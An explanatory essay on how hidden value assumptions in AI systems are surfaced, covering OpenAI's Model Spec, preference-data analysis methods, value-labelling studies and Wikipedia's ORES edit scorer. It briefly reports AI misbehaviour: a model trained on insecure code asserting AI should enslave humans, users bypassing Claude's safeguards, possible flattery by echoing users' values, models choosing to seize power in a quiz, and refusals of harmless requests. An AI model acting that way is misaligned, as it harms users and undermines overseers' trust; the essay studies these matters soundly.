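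As with other corrections, the difficulty is deciding how far the complaint should spread. Suppose a chatbot gives five coping techniques to somebody whose father has just died, and a counsellor comments that this is too much advice. Any of these principles would fix the reply:

- Offer no more than one suggestion at a time.
- Acknowledge a bereavement before offering suggestions.
- Don't give advice unless the person asks for it.

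The third principle could endanger someone who describes a plan to hurt themselves and asks for nothing. The counsellor probably didn't mean that, but the comment doesn't rule it out. The software should therefore show the counsellor how each principle would change several other conversations before it adds any principle to the policy.

PolicyCraft, which Feng and colleagues also mention, helps a community design policy by starting with cases, which members discuss and vote on. This is likely to expose the kind of disagreement that the two definitions of bullying concealed. Members who all support a rule against "harassment" may vote differently on whether a particular joke breaks it. They then have to change the wording, accept an exception or acknowledge that they disagree. They can't decide which to do from the vote alone, since a narrow majority might reflect different values or just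 different guesses about what the joker meant.

### Asking the public

Anthropic sought public input on the rules for its models through Collective Constitutional AI in 2023, and OpenAI did the same through its collective alignment work in 2025. OpenAI also invited comments on the values and compromises in the latest version of its Model Spec, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The company had earlier said in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wanted AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape".

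The public's influence on a model's behaviour can weaken at several steps. The company chooses whom to ask and what to ask about, then decides which suggestions to adopt. Somebody has to put those suggestions into words, and the model has to apply the words as the public meant them. For example, a large majority might support a rule that models should respect everyone's beliefs, but not agree on whether respect allows a model to contradict a false belief about vaccines. If the company reports only the majority's support for the rule, its own staff or the model has to decide that question.

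Lam and colleagues suggest letting outsiders review a policy map, point out gaps that affect them and propose new concepts. They didn't test this, but the twelve employees in their study rarely came up with the same concept even though they all worked at one company, so people from other backgrounds would probably add many more. The company would have to publish which proposals it declined and why, or contributors couldn't tell whether they had influenced anything.

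### What an ordinary user may change

Most people never help to draft a model's rules, but they can change some of its behaviour for themselves. OpenAI explains how much they can change in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to act. The latest version, introduced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the guidance under five values. Models should be faithful to human intent, minimise harm, be honest and transparent, support people's ability to make their own choices, and act with care.

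The Spec doesn't assign weights to its values, but it does rank instructions by who gives them, in an order OpenAI calls the chain of command. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the outer limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that developers direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within what OpenAI and the developer allow. For example, if a developer limited a chatbot to questions about train tickets, a user couldn't simply instruct it to write an essay.

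Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), compared the new text with the old one and explains what the levels mean in practice:

| Level | Can a user change it? |
|---|---|
| Root | No. Only the Spec itself can contain root-level instructions |
| User | Yes, by explicitly telling the model to behave differently |
| Guideline | Yes, explicitly or through context that suggests a different preference |

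The level of a rule is therefore a value assumption about who should have the final say. In the new version, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level. A user can now explicitly tell a model to give less weight to a task's side effects, even though some of them may fall on other people. Mowshowitz regrets this, but he also consulted Claude Opus, whose answer was that the change made no practical difference to what users could already do.

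One of OpenAI's examples concerns hidden assumptions. If someone asks for help comparing job offers, the model may use a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, but it has to tell them it is assuming this and let them correct it, Infobae reports. Otherwise, if a person once complained about late shifts, the model might consistently favour office jobs without the person ever learning why.

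According to Mowshowitz, the Spec also encourages models to work context into their answers silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversations smoother, but it is in tension with the job example, because a model can't mention every assumption and has to decide which ones matter enough. It is useful to tell someone that an answer assumes they care more about hours than pay, but it would be tedious to tell them that it assumes they read English. Many cases fall in between, and users can't ask to see an assumption they don't know about.

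In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has said they are a committed Democrat and later asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should still present both sides' arguments unless the user explicitly requests a partisan view. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes another example, in which a user has told the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate dessert, the model should check whether they want to make an exception, and place the order if they do. It shouldn't ask if they want cupcakes for their child's class.

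Mowshowitz would like users to be able to bind themselves more tightly than this, at least by making an override inconvenient. When a person's preferences conflict, OpenAI gives priority to what they want now, after a reminder, while Mowshowitz would let them give priority to what they wanted earlier. Someone trying to stop gambling might well prefer his version, but someone who no longer agreed with a rule they had set a year ago might not.

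### Whose interests the Spec includes

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* listed three things the company needed to do, one of which was to protect itself from legal and reputational harm. Many companies would leave such a value assumption unstated. This assumption helps explain why a model might refuse a harmless request.

How OpenAI categorizes its guidance also matters. The new version removes most of the detailed style advice because, OpenAI argues, the right style depends on the user. Mowshowitz notes that the cuts include material on loving humanity and being curious, which used to have their own sections, and objects that these aren't matters of style. His objection is reasonable, because a company that calls something a style preference can remove it without appearing to change the model's values. The public record of changes at least lets readers notice such removals.

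Comparing two versions of the Spec shows how OpenAI changed the rules but not how the model changed. OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them on it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Users can read the Spec to learn how OpenAI intends the model to behave and to argue that a particular reply is wrong, but they can't use it to predict with confidence what the model will do. PolicyPad's users had an advantage because they could try each edit on a model straight away.

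### Examples that are too easy

The Spec includes examples of good and bad replies, which could help a model apply the rules as intended. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, with several reasons all supporting the same answer. The five values often conflict, and he thinks the examples don't show what a model should do in those cases.

In one example, a user asks a model to order a chicken pad thai for under $20. An old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy, which the user has never told the model about. Before placing the order, the model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy, rather than ignore it or add the note without asking. Mowshowitz finds the case odd, because pad thai normally comes with peanuts and someone with that allergy would be unlikely to order it from an unfamiliar restaurant.

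The example does show that a model should check before acting on private information. But checking takes almost no effort here, and a mistake could kill someone, so nearly any weighting of safety, privacy and convenience gives the same answer. An easy question about lotteries reveals little about a person's attitude to risk for the same reason. A more informative case would put these values in conflict. Suppose the restaurant closes in two minutes, the user isn't answering, and a note would reveal the allergy to a colleague who shares the account. People might disagree about what the model should do then, and a company would have to settle that disagreement.

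Companies may have good reasons to avoid such cases. Easy examples are less likely to embarrass the company, and a model may learn a basic rule better from a clear case than from one that divides experts. But readers still need difficult cases to see which value takes priority. The tools described above could supply them, since PolicyPad's scenarios and the edges of Policy Projector's concepts are good places to look for cases people disagree on.

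Lam and colleagues note that the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude included general principles, such as choosing the response that most encourages "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Mowshowitz describes the current version as mainly about character and virtue, and OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action. He thinks the difference between them has grown.

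Character may guide a model better than rules in situations that no rule anticipated, but it is probably harder to check from outside. A tester can easily see whether a model asked before adding the allergy note. Testers must use judgement to decide whether it behaved as a considerate person would, and they may disagree. However, the rule about the note may not help when the private information is about something other than an allergy.

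### The controls that users asked for

Users who want to change a model's values currently mostly have to type instructions. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked twelve researchers who use language models in their work what they would like instead. The participants kept diaries of times when a model's response didn't fit the situation. They then met in four groups for about three hours to work out which of their values had been at risk and design ways of responding.

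Many of the problems in the diaries were ordinary failures, such as invented sources or code that didn't work. Others involved assumptions about what matters. One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. When another was planning research with vulnerable people, a model responded that leaving out participants in a mental-health crisis conflicted with valuing lived experience. This participant's group later made care for people central to its goals.

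Several of the proposed controls would show what the model had assumed. They included:

- a world map of the places an answer draws on, with a compass to shift its focus
- a display of how the model had interpreted the request
- a statement of the theory of knowledge behind an answer
- radar-like charts of what the model knows about a subject, or of possible risks

The first would have immediately shown the American bias in the slavery results. But a model would need reliable information about what had influenced its answer, and a map that presents a guess as fact could be worse than no map.

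Other proposals would let people change the response. One participant wanted sliders for trading off values and prioritising moral standards. Others suggested filters for language, date and academic field, buttons to mark a reply as misunderstood or invalid, and a way to rewind a conversation that had gone wrong. One asked, partly as a joke, for a "shut-the-fuck-up button", which would give the system a clear signal. Someone would have to decide what moving a slider marked "reliability" does, as with controls generated from a request.

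Some participants wanted to use the model less. They proposed a guide to when a model was likely to be useful, daily limits on use, and a monument showing the environmental impact of everyone's requests. One group also suggested a shared library of prompts that work well. The Model Spec's levels determine which instructions a model should follow, but they don't help people decide whether to stop using it. Arzberger and colleagues treat deciding to stop as a legitimate way to act on one's values.

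Nobody built or tested any of these controls, and several proposals left out how they would work. The organisers had given participants pictures of sliders, buttons and displays to design with, so sliders and buttons were likely to appear in the results. The twelve participants came from the researchers' own academic networks and were used to thinking about evidence and method. Even so, some had little interest in correcting a model, and one said they knew no tricks for writing prompts and didn't particularly want to learn any. A company that relies on users to notice and correct its value assumptions will therefore hear mainly from the people who enjoy doing it.

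## How can people discover values that nobody wrote down?

A company can publish every rule it wrote for a chatbot and still not know everything the chatbot favours. Developers train it on recorded choices that come without reasons, and it generalises from them to new requests. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes or a liberal arts education. A standard preference model lacks that background knowledge, so if its features include alphabetical order, it treats that as an equally plausible reason.

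Models can generalise much further than their developers expect. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite research in which a language model trained to write insecure code also behaved maliciously on unrelated subjects, asserting that AI should enslave humans.

Researchers look for unwritten values in people's recorded choices and in what models do. A value may appear in a chatbot's replies, help predict which replies people choose, or cause the chatbot's behaviour. Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others, since a chatbot could mention fairness constantly without fairness ever changing its advice. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes too.

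### Two explanations for the same choices

Suppose an annotator compares five pairs of replies about train travel, and every fact in a reply takes 20 words.

| Pair | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 words, 6 facts | 60 words, 3 facts |
| 2 | 200 words, 10 facts | 80 words, 4 facts |
| 3 | 160 words, 8 facts | 100 words, 5 facts |
| 4 | 60 words, 3 facts | 140 words, 7 facts |
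| 5 | 180 words, 9 facts | 40 words, 2 facts |

"Prefer longer" and "prefer more detailed" predict the same four of the five choices. A model with a weight for each would fit equally well with all the weight on length, all on detail, or any mixture. Thousands more comparisons in which the two rules agree wouldn't show which one better explains the choices.

The software will still settle on some mixture of length and detail. A common method penalises the sum of the squared weights. If the designer measures length in units of 20 words, this penalty divides the credit equally between length and detail. If the designer measures it in single words, the same annotator choices give length more than 99% of the credit, because the larger numbers need only a small weight, which is penalised less.

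Whether an annotator prefers long replies or informative ones matters when the longer reply contains fewer facts. Suppose one reply spends 300 words repeating three facts, and another gives five facts in 100 words. A chatbot rewarded for length would learn to write the first kind. Asking the annotator to compare the two replies would help show which property they prefer. But the annotator may have been following neither rule, and instead liked replies that sounded confident.

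### Principles that reproduce the choices

Constitutional AI starts with written principles and uses them to judge replies. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with the judgements and look for principles that would reproduce them:

1. A language model reads each comparison with its recorded choice and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
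2. The software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group at random.
3. A language model applies each remaining principle to every comparison and reports which reply it favours, or that it isn't relevant.
4. The software discards principles that don't help to reproduce the choices, and those that apply to less than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by how many choices they get right minus how many they get wrong, and keeps the top few, usually five.

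To test the list, the researchers give it to a language model and count how many of the recorded choices the model reproduces. They first tried this on 30 invented comparisons that followed three known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. Using the lists, the model reproduced about 87% of the choices.

They then used AlpacaEval, a collection of human choices between chatbot replies, with 65 comparisons for finding principles and another 65 for testing them. Language models already agreed with most of these choices without any principles, so good accuracy would not show that the principles explained anything. The researchers therefore also tested the principles with every choice reversed. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without principles and 66% with them. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same lists of principles,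 so a list's accuracy depends partly on which model uses it.

When the researchers skipped testing the principles and picked them at random, agreement with the reversed choices fell from 66% to 41%. A language model can easily suggest plausible reasons for a single choice, but many of them fail on the rest of the data.

To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles from 1,000 comparisons, picked out the suspicious ones by hand, and tested them on about 13,000 more comparisons. When only one reply used a numbered list, or one used it more clearly, annotators chose that reply 73% of the time in AlpacaEval and 72% in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. A principle favouring "overly lengthy" replies matched 57% of choices in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, and 58% in PRISM. PRISM's annotators chose replies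 that put neutrality above information 58% of the time, but Chatbot Arena's users chose them 41% of the time.

These principles predict the annotators' choices but may not be their reasons for them. Nobody asked the annotators whether they found the longer replies "overly" long, and they may have wanted the extra detail. The lists also varied between runs. On AlpacaEval, three of six runs produced a principle favouring verbose or redundant replies, yet one list included a principle favouring concise ones.

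Findeis and colleagues warn that someone could pick whichever explanation supports a prejudice about a demographic group. Their study compared PRISM annotators born in two regions. The resulting explanations suggested that one group liked concise replies and the other often wanted more detail. But the researchers had only 30 comparisons for the first group and 80 for the second, too few to set any aside for testing.

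### Features that differ between replies

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts with the replies instead of asking a model to explain the choices. Like Policy Projector, it represents each reply's meaning as a list of numbers. For each pair of replies, it then subtracts one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four for each pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description on 300 other pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

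The first part of this method needs no human choices, so developers can use it to check which preferences a dataset could measure before they pay anyone to choose. If both replies in every pair are secular in outlook, people's choices can't reveal a preference between secular and traditional values. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's replies differed mainly in tone and in whether the chatbot engaged with the question. Replies in Community Alignment, a dataset whose annotators had the same instructions, differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

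The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. Some of the preferences they found would probably surprise a developer:

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in its chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (the later name of Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
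| HH-RLHF (choices about helpfulness and harm) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that annotators had probably chosen against sustainability because it had little to do with what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A model trained on these choices could still learn to avoid sustainability when it is relevant, and so pick up a value that few of the annotators held.

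On average, the features predicted choices with a score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766. The features therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and the remaining third could come partly from values the method missed.

Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices. In a sample of 5,000 explanations, 60% matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for features that weren't active in that pair. This is some evidence that the features reflect people's reasons, although people are often wrong about why they chose something.

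Movva and colleagues also compared their own method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets. Of the top 50 features from each method, 43 of theirs reliably predicted choices, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. They acknowledge that the older method finds broader principles that may complement their own. But Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference for unsafe replies on LMArena, so data may contain a harmful principle even when one method finds none.

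### Changing the data to test for a cause

Movva and colleagues then tested whether the choices against refusals affected a trained model. They reversed up to 1,000 of the LMArena comparisons in which this feature was strongest, so that the refusal won. A reward model trained on the original choices got 8.9% of the questions in a safety test right, where guessing would get 25%. When trained with the reversed choices, it got 46.2%, with no loss of accuracy on other subjects such as maths.

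The experiment gives much stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the recorded choices changed which replies the reward model favoured. Those choices were therefore at least partly responsible for its preference for unsafe replies. The experiment can't show why people made them. Some may have wanted the harmful content, while others may have been testing the chatbot's limits. The experiment also tested only the reward model, and a chatbot trained with it might change by a different amount.

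The reversal was a value judgement too, because the researchers decided that these preferences shouldn't count. Few people would object in this case, but a company could use the same technique to remove any preference it disliked.

A model may also fail to learn the preferences in its data accurately. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* describes a way to check this by training probes, simple models that estimate from a chatbot's internal activity what feedback an output would have received. Comparing these estimates with the real feedback indicates how accurately the chatbot has learned it.

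### Profiles that people can edit

People whose choices have trained a model can check its inferences directly if the inferences are visible. Wojtowicz and colleagues built a research prototype that displays them. For a set of moral dilemmas, a language model generates reasons for choosing each option, then condenses them into ten dimensions, including privacy. After each choice, the system shows a few provisional statements about the person, such as that they like actions that preserve personal boundaries. In one version, people confirm or remove each statement, and in the other they can move it to a different point on a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

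The software averages the edited inferences and pulls the person's weights towards that average. Suppose it infers a liking for privacy, worth 0.6, after each of four choices, and the person removes two of these statements. The average becomes (0.6 + 0.6 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.3. Removing a statement counts as indifference, so someone who dislikes privacy needs the version with the scale. The final weights are a compromise between the edits and the original choices, so a deleted inference may still influence the system.

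The researchers tested the method with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films. A model limited to the named dimensions predicted new choices better than one limited to random dimensions, and people's edits could improve the predictions further. Participants also preferred the resulting profiles. The improved predictions are better evidence than participants' preference, since a readable profile may be convincing even when it is wrong.

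People can correct only the dimensions that the language model proposed. In the moral dilemmas, films and wines that the researchers examined, these dimensions covered 14% to 17% of the variation between options, and in chatbot replies they covered 6%. Much of the rest may be irrelevant differences in wording, but it could also include a value that matters to someone, who would have no statement to edit. An everyday assistant would be harder still, because its users mostly make requests and seldom choose between two options.

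### Counting values in real conversations

Developers can also look for values in what a chatbot has already written. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025. They removed those that mainly called for facts, which left 308,210. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label the values in Claude's replies. For example, when a user complains that their job doesn't suit them, the label might be "personal agency" if Claude suggests reshaping the role, or "professional growth" if it suggests using the job to build new skills.

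This produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). The frequency of others depended heavily on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. A few rare labels, such as "dominance" and "amorality", helped Anthropic find conversations in which users may have bypassed Claude's safeguards.

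Human reviewers judged that the labels accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. That is reassuring, but several labels could fit the same reply, and agreeing that one fits is easier than choosing it independently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also largely labeling its own replies, since 91% of the conversations in the original sample were with that model. Huang and colleagues note that Claude's training may predispose it to find helpfulness.

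The labels describe values expressed in text, which may reflect the task more than the people taking part in it. The most common value among users was "authenticity", and it appeared most often in conversations about marketing content, fiction and career materials. Someone who asks for an advert that sounds authentic isn't necessarily expressing a personal value. In 20.1% of supportive exchanges, Claude also repeated a value that the user had expressed, compared with 1.2% of exchanges where it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this repetition is appropriate or just flattery.

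Values that never appear are harder to count. If Claude advised thousands of unhappy employees and never mentioned joining a union, the omission would not show up in any label, so a researcher would have to think of unions and then search for mentions of them.

### Making a model choose between values

A reply that is both honest and kind doesn't show which value the model would give up when the two conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) therefore drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. They also added versions in which the user clearly favoured one side, bringing the total to more than 410,000 requests. In one, a user who is presenting to the board in half an hour asks for a paragraph promising, with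 no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will "definitely" halve IT costs.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), then placed every model's answer on it. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores and used 1.5 as the threshold for a serious conflict. Six models scoring 5 and six scoring 2 would just reach that threshold. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

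Claude models tended to favor ethical responsibility, Gemini tended to favor emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok tended to favor efficiency. Newer models have since replaced all twelve, so current models may not share these tendencies.

Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the company's published Model Spec, with three language models judging the responses by majority vote. In a random sample of the requests, all five models passed on 76.1% and all five failed on 1.1%. Where OpenAI's models strongly disagreed with each other, those figures were 17.9% and 5.1%. After reading such cases, the researchers concluded that many came from principles that contradict each other or have more than one reasonable interpretation. For any particular case, though, a developer would have to rule out that the rule was clear and training had failed to instil it.

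The judges agreed only about 70% of the time. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough to fail a reply. The choice of how to combine the judges' votes therefore affects how often a model appears to break its rules.

This method shows how models resolve conflicts in their answers, which is more informative than counting the values they mention. It doesn't reveal what in a model or its training produced the answer. Because the method searches for disagreement, it also misses any assumption that all twelve models share.

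### Asking models for their opinions

CivAI's *AI Opinions* is a simpler, interactive demonstration in which members of the public answer ethical, social and political questions and compare their answers with those of 20 AI models. The questions include how to vote in the 2024 US presidential election and whether AI systems should have rights. Users can also see how the answers change when a model takes on a role, such as a judge or a religious leader. CivAI, an American non-profit, makes demonstrations like this to educate the public and doesn't present them as research papers.

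A reporter tried the demo ten times for The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions*. One question asked models to choose their favourite person from four technology executives and Mahatma Gandhi. Nearly every model, including the older Grok-3, picked Gandhi. Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 picked Elon Musk every time, and Grok 4.1 Fast's stated reason was that Musk had founded and led the company that built the model.

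The Musk answers are so consistent that they are probably not an accident, and it seems very unlikely that anyone at xAI wrote a rule requiring them. Gandhi's popularity is much weaker evidence, because the alternatives were all technology executives. Another question described a government that rigs elections and makes dissidents disappear. Most models chose to overthrow it and take power themselves, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to do nothing. Someone who compared only the answers would have misunderstood Claude's position, because Claude objected to the limited options in its explanation and said it wasn't recommending inaction.

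CivAI argues that models lack stable values, partly because their answers change with the role they are told to play. But a model that answers differently as a judge may just be following the instruction. A different answer when the same options are reordered would be better evidence of instability. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, which covers models from 2026, tests for this by making models choose between pairs of people, companies or countries and presenting every pair in both orders. If the choice changes with the order, the dashboard records a tie. It also varies the question, for instance asking which of two people the model trusts more and which it cares about more.

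Asking in both orders removes a bias towards whichever option comes first, but the dashboard asks only once in each order. A model that chose at random would still pick the same person both times in half the pairs. Thousands of pairs make the overall ranking more reliable than any single result. But the ranking leaves out refusals, so it would omit an objection like Claude's, which may be a model's clearest statement of a value.

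These questions don't show whether a model's stated opinions affect its work. A tester could check this for Grok's stated fondness for Musk by having it summarise a business dispute involving him, then replacing his name with someone else's and asking again. If the summaries were consistently kinder to Musk, his name would be the cause, regardless of whom Grok named as its favourite person.

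## Do these tools make hidden value assumptions visible in practice?

Researchers who go looking for a hidden value can often find one if they have enough time and access. The people who use a system, or live with its decisions, usually have less of both. For a tool to help them, it has to pass five tests:

- Display: the tool shows the assumption.
- Notice: people see it.
- Understanding: they grasp what it does and whom it affects.
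- Control: they can change it.
- Effect: the change reaches the system that makes the real decisions.

Suppose software for the food service excluded every pantry more than thirty minutes away. The settings page might list this cut-off, but a dispatcher might never open the page, or might mistake the cut-off for a legal limit on how long food can travel. Someone who understood it might not have permission to change it, or might change it only in a test version, leaving the live one unchanged. People can also notice an assumption that no screen displays, for example if staff at a pantry thirty-one minutes away keep asking why they get nothing.

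Participants at 412 Food Rescue noticed inconsistencies in their views, and Policy Projector's users found gaps in their rules. Neither group was changing a live system. Wikipedia provides evidence on all five tests because its volunteers can inspect the software that judges their edits, argue about it in public and sometimes switch it off.

### Scoring edits on Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and most changes appear immediately. In *ORES*, Halfaker and Geiger (2020) calculate that checking a day's 290,000 edits across all languages would take 483 hours at ten edits a minute. A model that picks out the most suspicious tenth reduces this to about 48 hours. But volunteers who hunted vandals built most of the early tools and put speed ahead of welcoming newcomers. Halfaker and Geiger blame the resulting impersonal treatment for a steady decline in the number of editors.

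ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service, went online in July 2015. It gives each edit a probability of being damaging, and other software or people decide what to do about the edit. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that owns Wikipedia's servers, ran the service, but volunteers could request new models, label the training data and build their own tools that used the scores.

Labelling the data exposed an assumption almost at once. When the team discussed "damaging" edits with patrollers, the volunteers who check new changes, it learned that they wanted to treat vandalism very differently from a beginner's honest mistake. The team therefore built a separate model to estimate whether an edit was made in good faith. Tools could then advise a reviewer to be careful and to message the editor, as MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence Aims to Make Wikipedia Friendlier and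 Better* (2015) reported.

### Who sets the threshold

A score leads to a decision only when someone picks a threshold. At one setting that Halfaker and Geiger describe, ORES catches 75% of damaging edits and patrollers can skip 88% of all edits, but only 21.5% of the flagged edits are damaging. Out of 1,000 edits, the system would flag 120, of which about 26 are damaging and 94 are fine, and it would miss about 9 damaging ones. That may be acceptable if a person reads every flagged edit, but a bot that undid all 120 would also undo the 94 fine ones.

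At first, the engineers had to redeploy the service whenever somebody needed a new threshold, but they later let tool developers request one by stating a condition. A developer can ask for the threshold that leaves patrollers the fewest edits to check while catching 75% of the damage. For a bot, the developer might ask to catch as much damage as possible while keeping at least 90% of flagged edits damaging. Such a request puts the value assumption in numbers, since the developer accepts that up to one in ten of the edits the bot undoes will be good.

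PatruBOT showed what can happen when a developer doesn't think about the choice of threshold. A volunteer on Spanish Wikipedia wrote it to undo any edit that ORES scored above a threshold, and the threshold was far too low. Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020) report in *Keeping Community in the Loop* that the model was wrong about 75% of the edits it flagged at that setting. Editors noticed the effects of the threshold but didn't know it existed, so they asked the ORES team why ORES didn't like their edits.

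Spanish Wikipedians then collected examples of the bot's mistakes on a wiki page and agreed that it should stop, and an administrator blocked its account. A replacement, SeroBOT, took over in 2018 with a higher threshold. The community had therefore understood the problem well enough to change what happened to real edits.

Accounts differ on how long this took. Halfaker and Geiger write that an administrator was quickly able to stop the bot, whereas Smith and colleagues write that it ran for weeks and the community couldn't turn it off. Aaron Halfaker, who created ORES, co-wrote both papers. Both accounts could be true if people spent weeks working out what was wrong and then blocked the bot within minutes, but many good edits would have disappeared in the meantime.

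Discussing examples without technical terms such as "precision" may have helped the Spanish editors. Smith and colleagues suggest letting communities request a model by its error rates, and propose "minimum false-negative-for-newcomers" as part of a request meant to protect newcomers. But in the same paper, a false positive is a good edit that ORES wrongly predicts to be damaging, so a false negative is damage that ORES misses. Taken literally, the request would catch more of newcomers' bad edits, probably by flagging more of their good ones. If researchers can mix up these terms, a volunteer choosing from a menu could easily do the same.

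### Bias against anonymous editors

Shortly after ORES launched, people reported that it was biased against editors who hadn't registered an account. The team could check this because ORES lets users change a feature of an edit and request a new score. In one published example, ORES gives the same edit a 6.1% chance of being damaging if a registered user made it and an 8.8% chance if an anonymous user did.

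The team then rescored a set of test edits as though anonymous editors had made all of them, and again as though newcomers had. The type of model ORES then used flagged nearly every edit as damaging in both cases. Gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, could still separate good edits from bad. The engineers had already been considering a change of method, and the English model later used gradient boosting. Halfaker and Geiger say that without complaints from users, the team would probably not have noticed how badly the old models performed.

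*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) also reports a large disparity on Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of facts, where the ORES model had a disparate impact ratio of 5.69 for anonymous editors. A ratio of 1 would normally mean that the system flags anonymous and registered editors at the same rate. Anonymous changes are more likely to be vandalism, so some of the gap is justified, but the ratio doesn't show how much. The fairest system in the comparison ignored all information about the editor. The researchers selected a different one that was fairer than ORES, and nobody could tell from its scores that they had passed over the fairest system.

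ORES itself has a value assumption in what it leaves out. Halfaker didn't want it to look at people's "rap sheets", so he excluded how others had reacted to their edits, such as earlier warnings. He told Smith and colleagues that this choice might have almost doubled the number of edits patrollers had to review. He said this bothered him, but he still thought the choice was right, and it may well be. But patrollers with long queues would see no sign of the trade-off, and they could not reverse it by adjusting the threshold.

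### Audits by volunteers

On Italian Wikipedia, a volunteer set up a page where patrollers could report ORES's mistakes. Within hours, people had sorted the false alarms by theme. One group involved "ha", which means "has" in Italian, but which ORES treated as laughter because vandals in other languages often type it. The engineers removed the word from the Italian model's list of informal language. This was a bug rather than a dispute about values, but grouping errors in the same way could expose a value assumption, since a single wrong decision can look like an accident when it is seen alone.

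The Basque Wikipedia case was closer to a question of values. After a year of using a model that rated article quality, a volunteer noticed that it seemed to put too much weight on links to categories, the subject headings under which Wikipedia files its articles. The engineers removed those features and retrained the model. Its measured performance fell slightly, so a team that looked only at the performance figures would have rejected the change, but editors said the new ratings matched their understanding of quality better.

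Levonian, Halfaker and Terveen (2024) observe in *ORES-Inspect* that most feedback on Wikipedia's models starts when somebody notices one bad prediction while doing something else. To get it fixed, that person has to find more examples, show that they form a pattern and convince the engineers. ORES-Inspect is an open-source website meant to help with the first two steps. It draws on 35.6 million edits from 2019 and lets people filter them, for instance to edits by newcomers or to articles on LGBT history. It then shows cases where ORES predicted damage but nobody undid the edit within a year, or predicted no damage but somebody undid it. The user labels these cases and can compare error rates between groups.

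This is a good way to find mistakes that the community didn't share. But Levonian and colleagues say that ORES's predictions directly influence whether an edit is undone. If ORES wrongly flags a newcomer's edit and a patroller undoes it in response, the prediction and the outcome agree, so the case won't appear in either list. The tool could therefore miss bias in the cases where that bias did the most damage. Levonian and colleagues planned to interview editors about the tool but had no results yet.

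### What Wikipedia's editors wanted

Smith and colleagues interviewed sixteen people involved with ORES, including editors, volunteer developers, Wikimedia staff and researchers. Five values came up across these groups. The interviewees wanted ORES and the tools built on it to reduce the work of maintaining Wikipedia, leave the final decision to humans, suit different ways of working, encourage all kinds of editors, and help people establish whom and what to trust.

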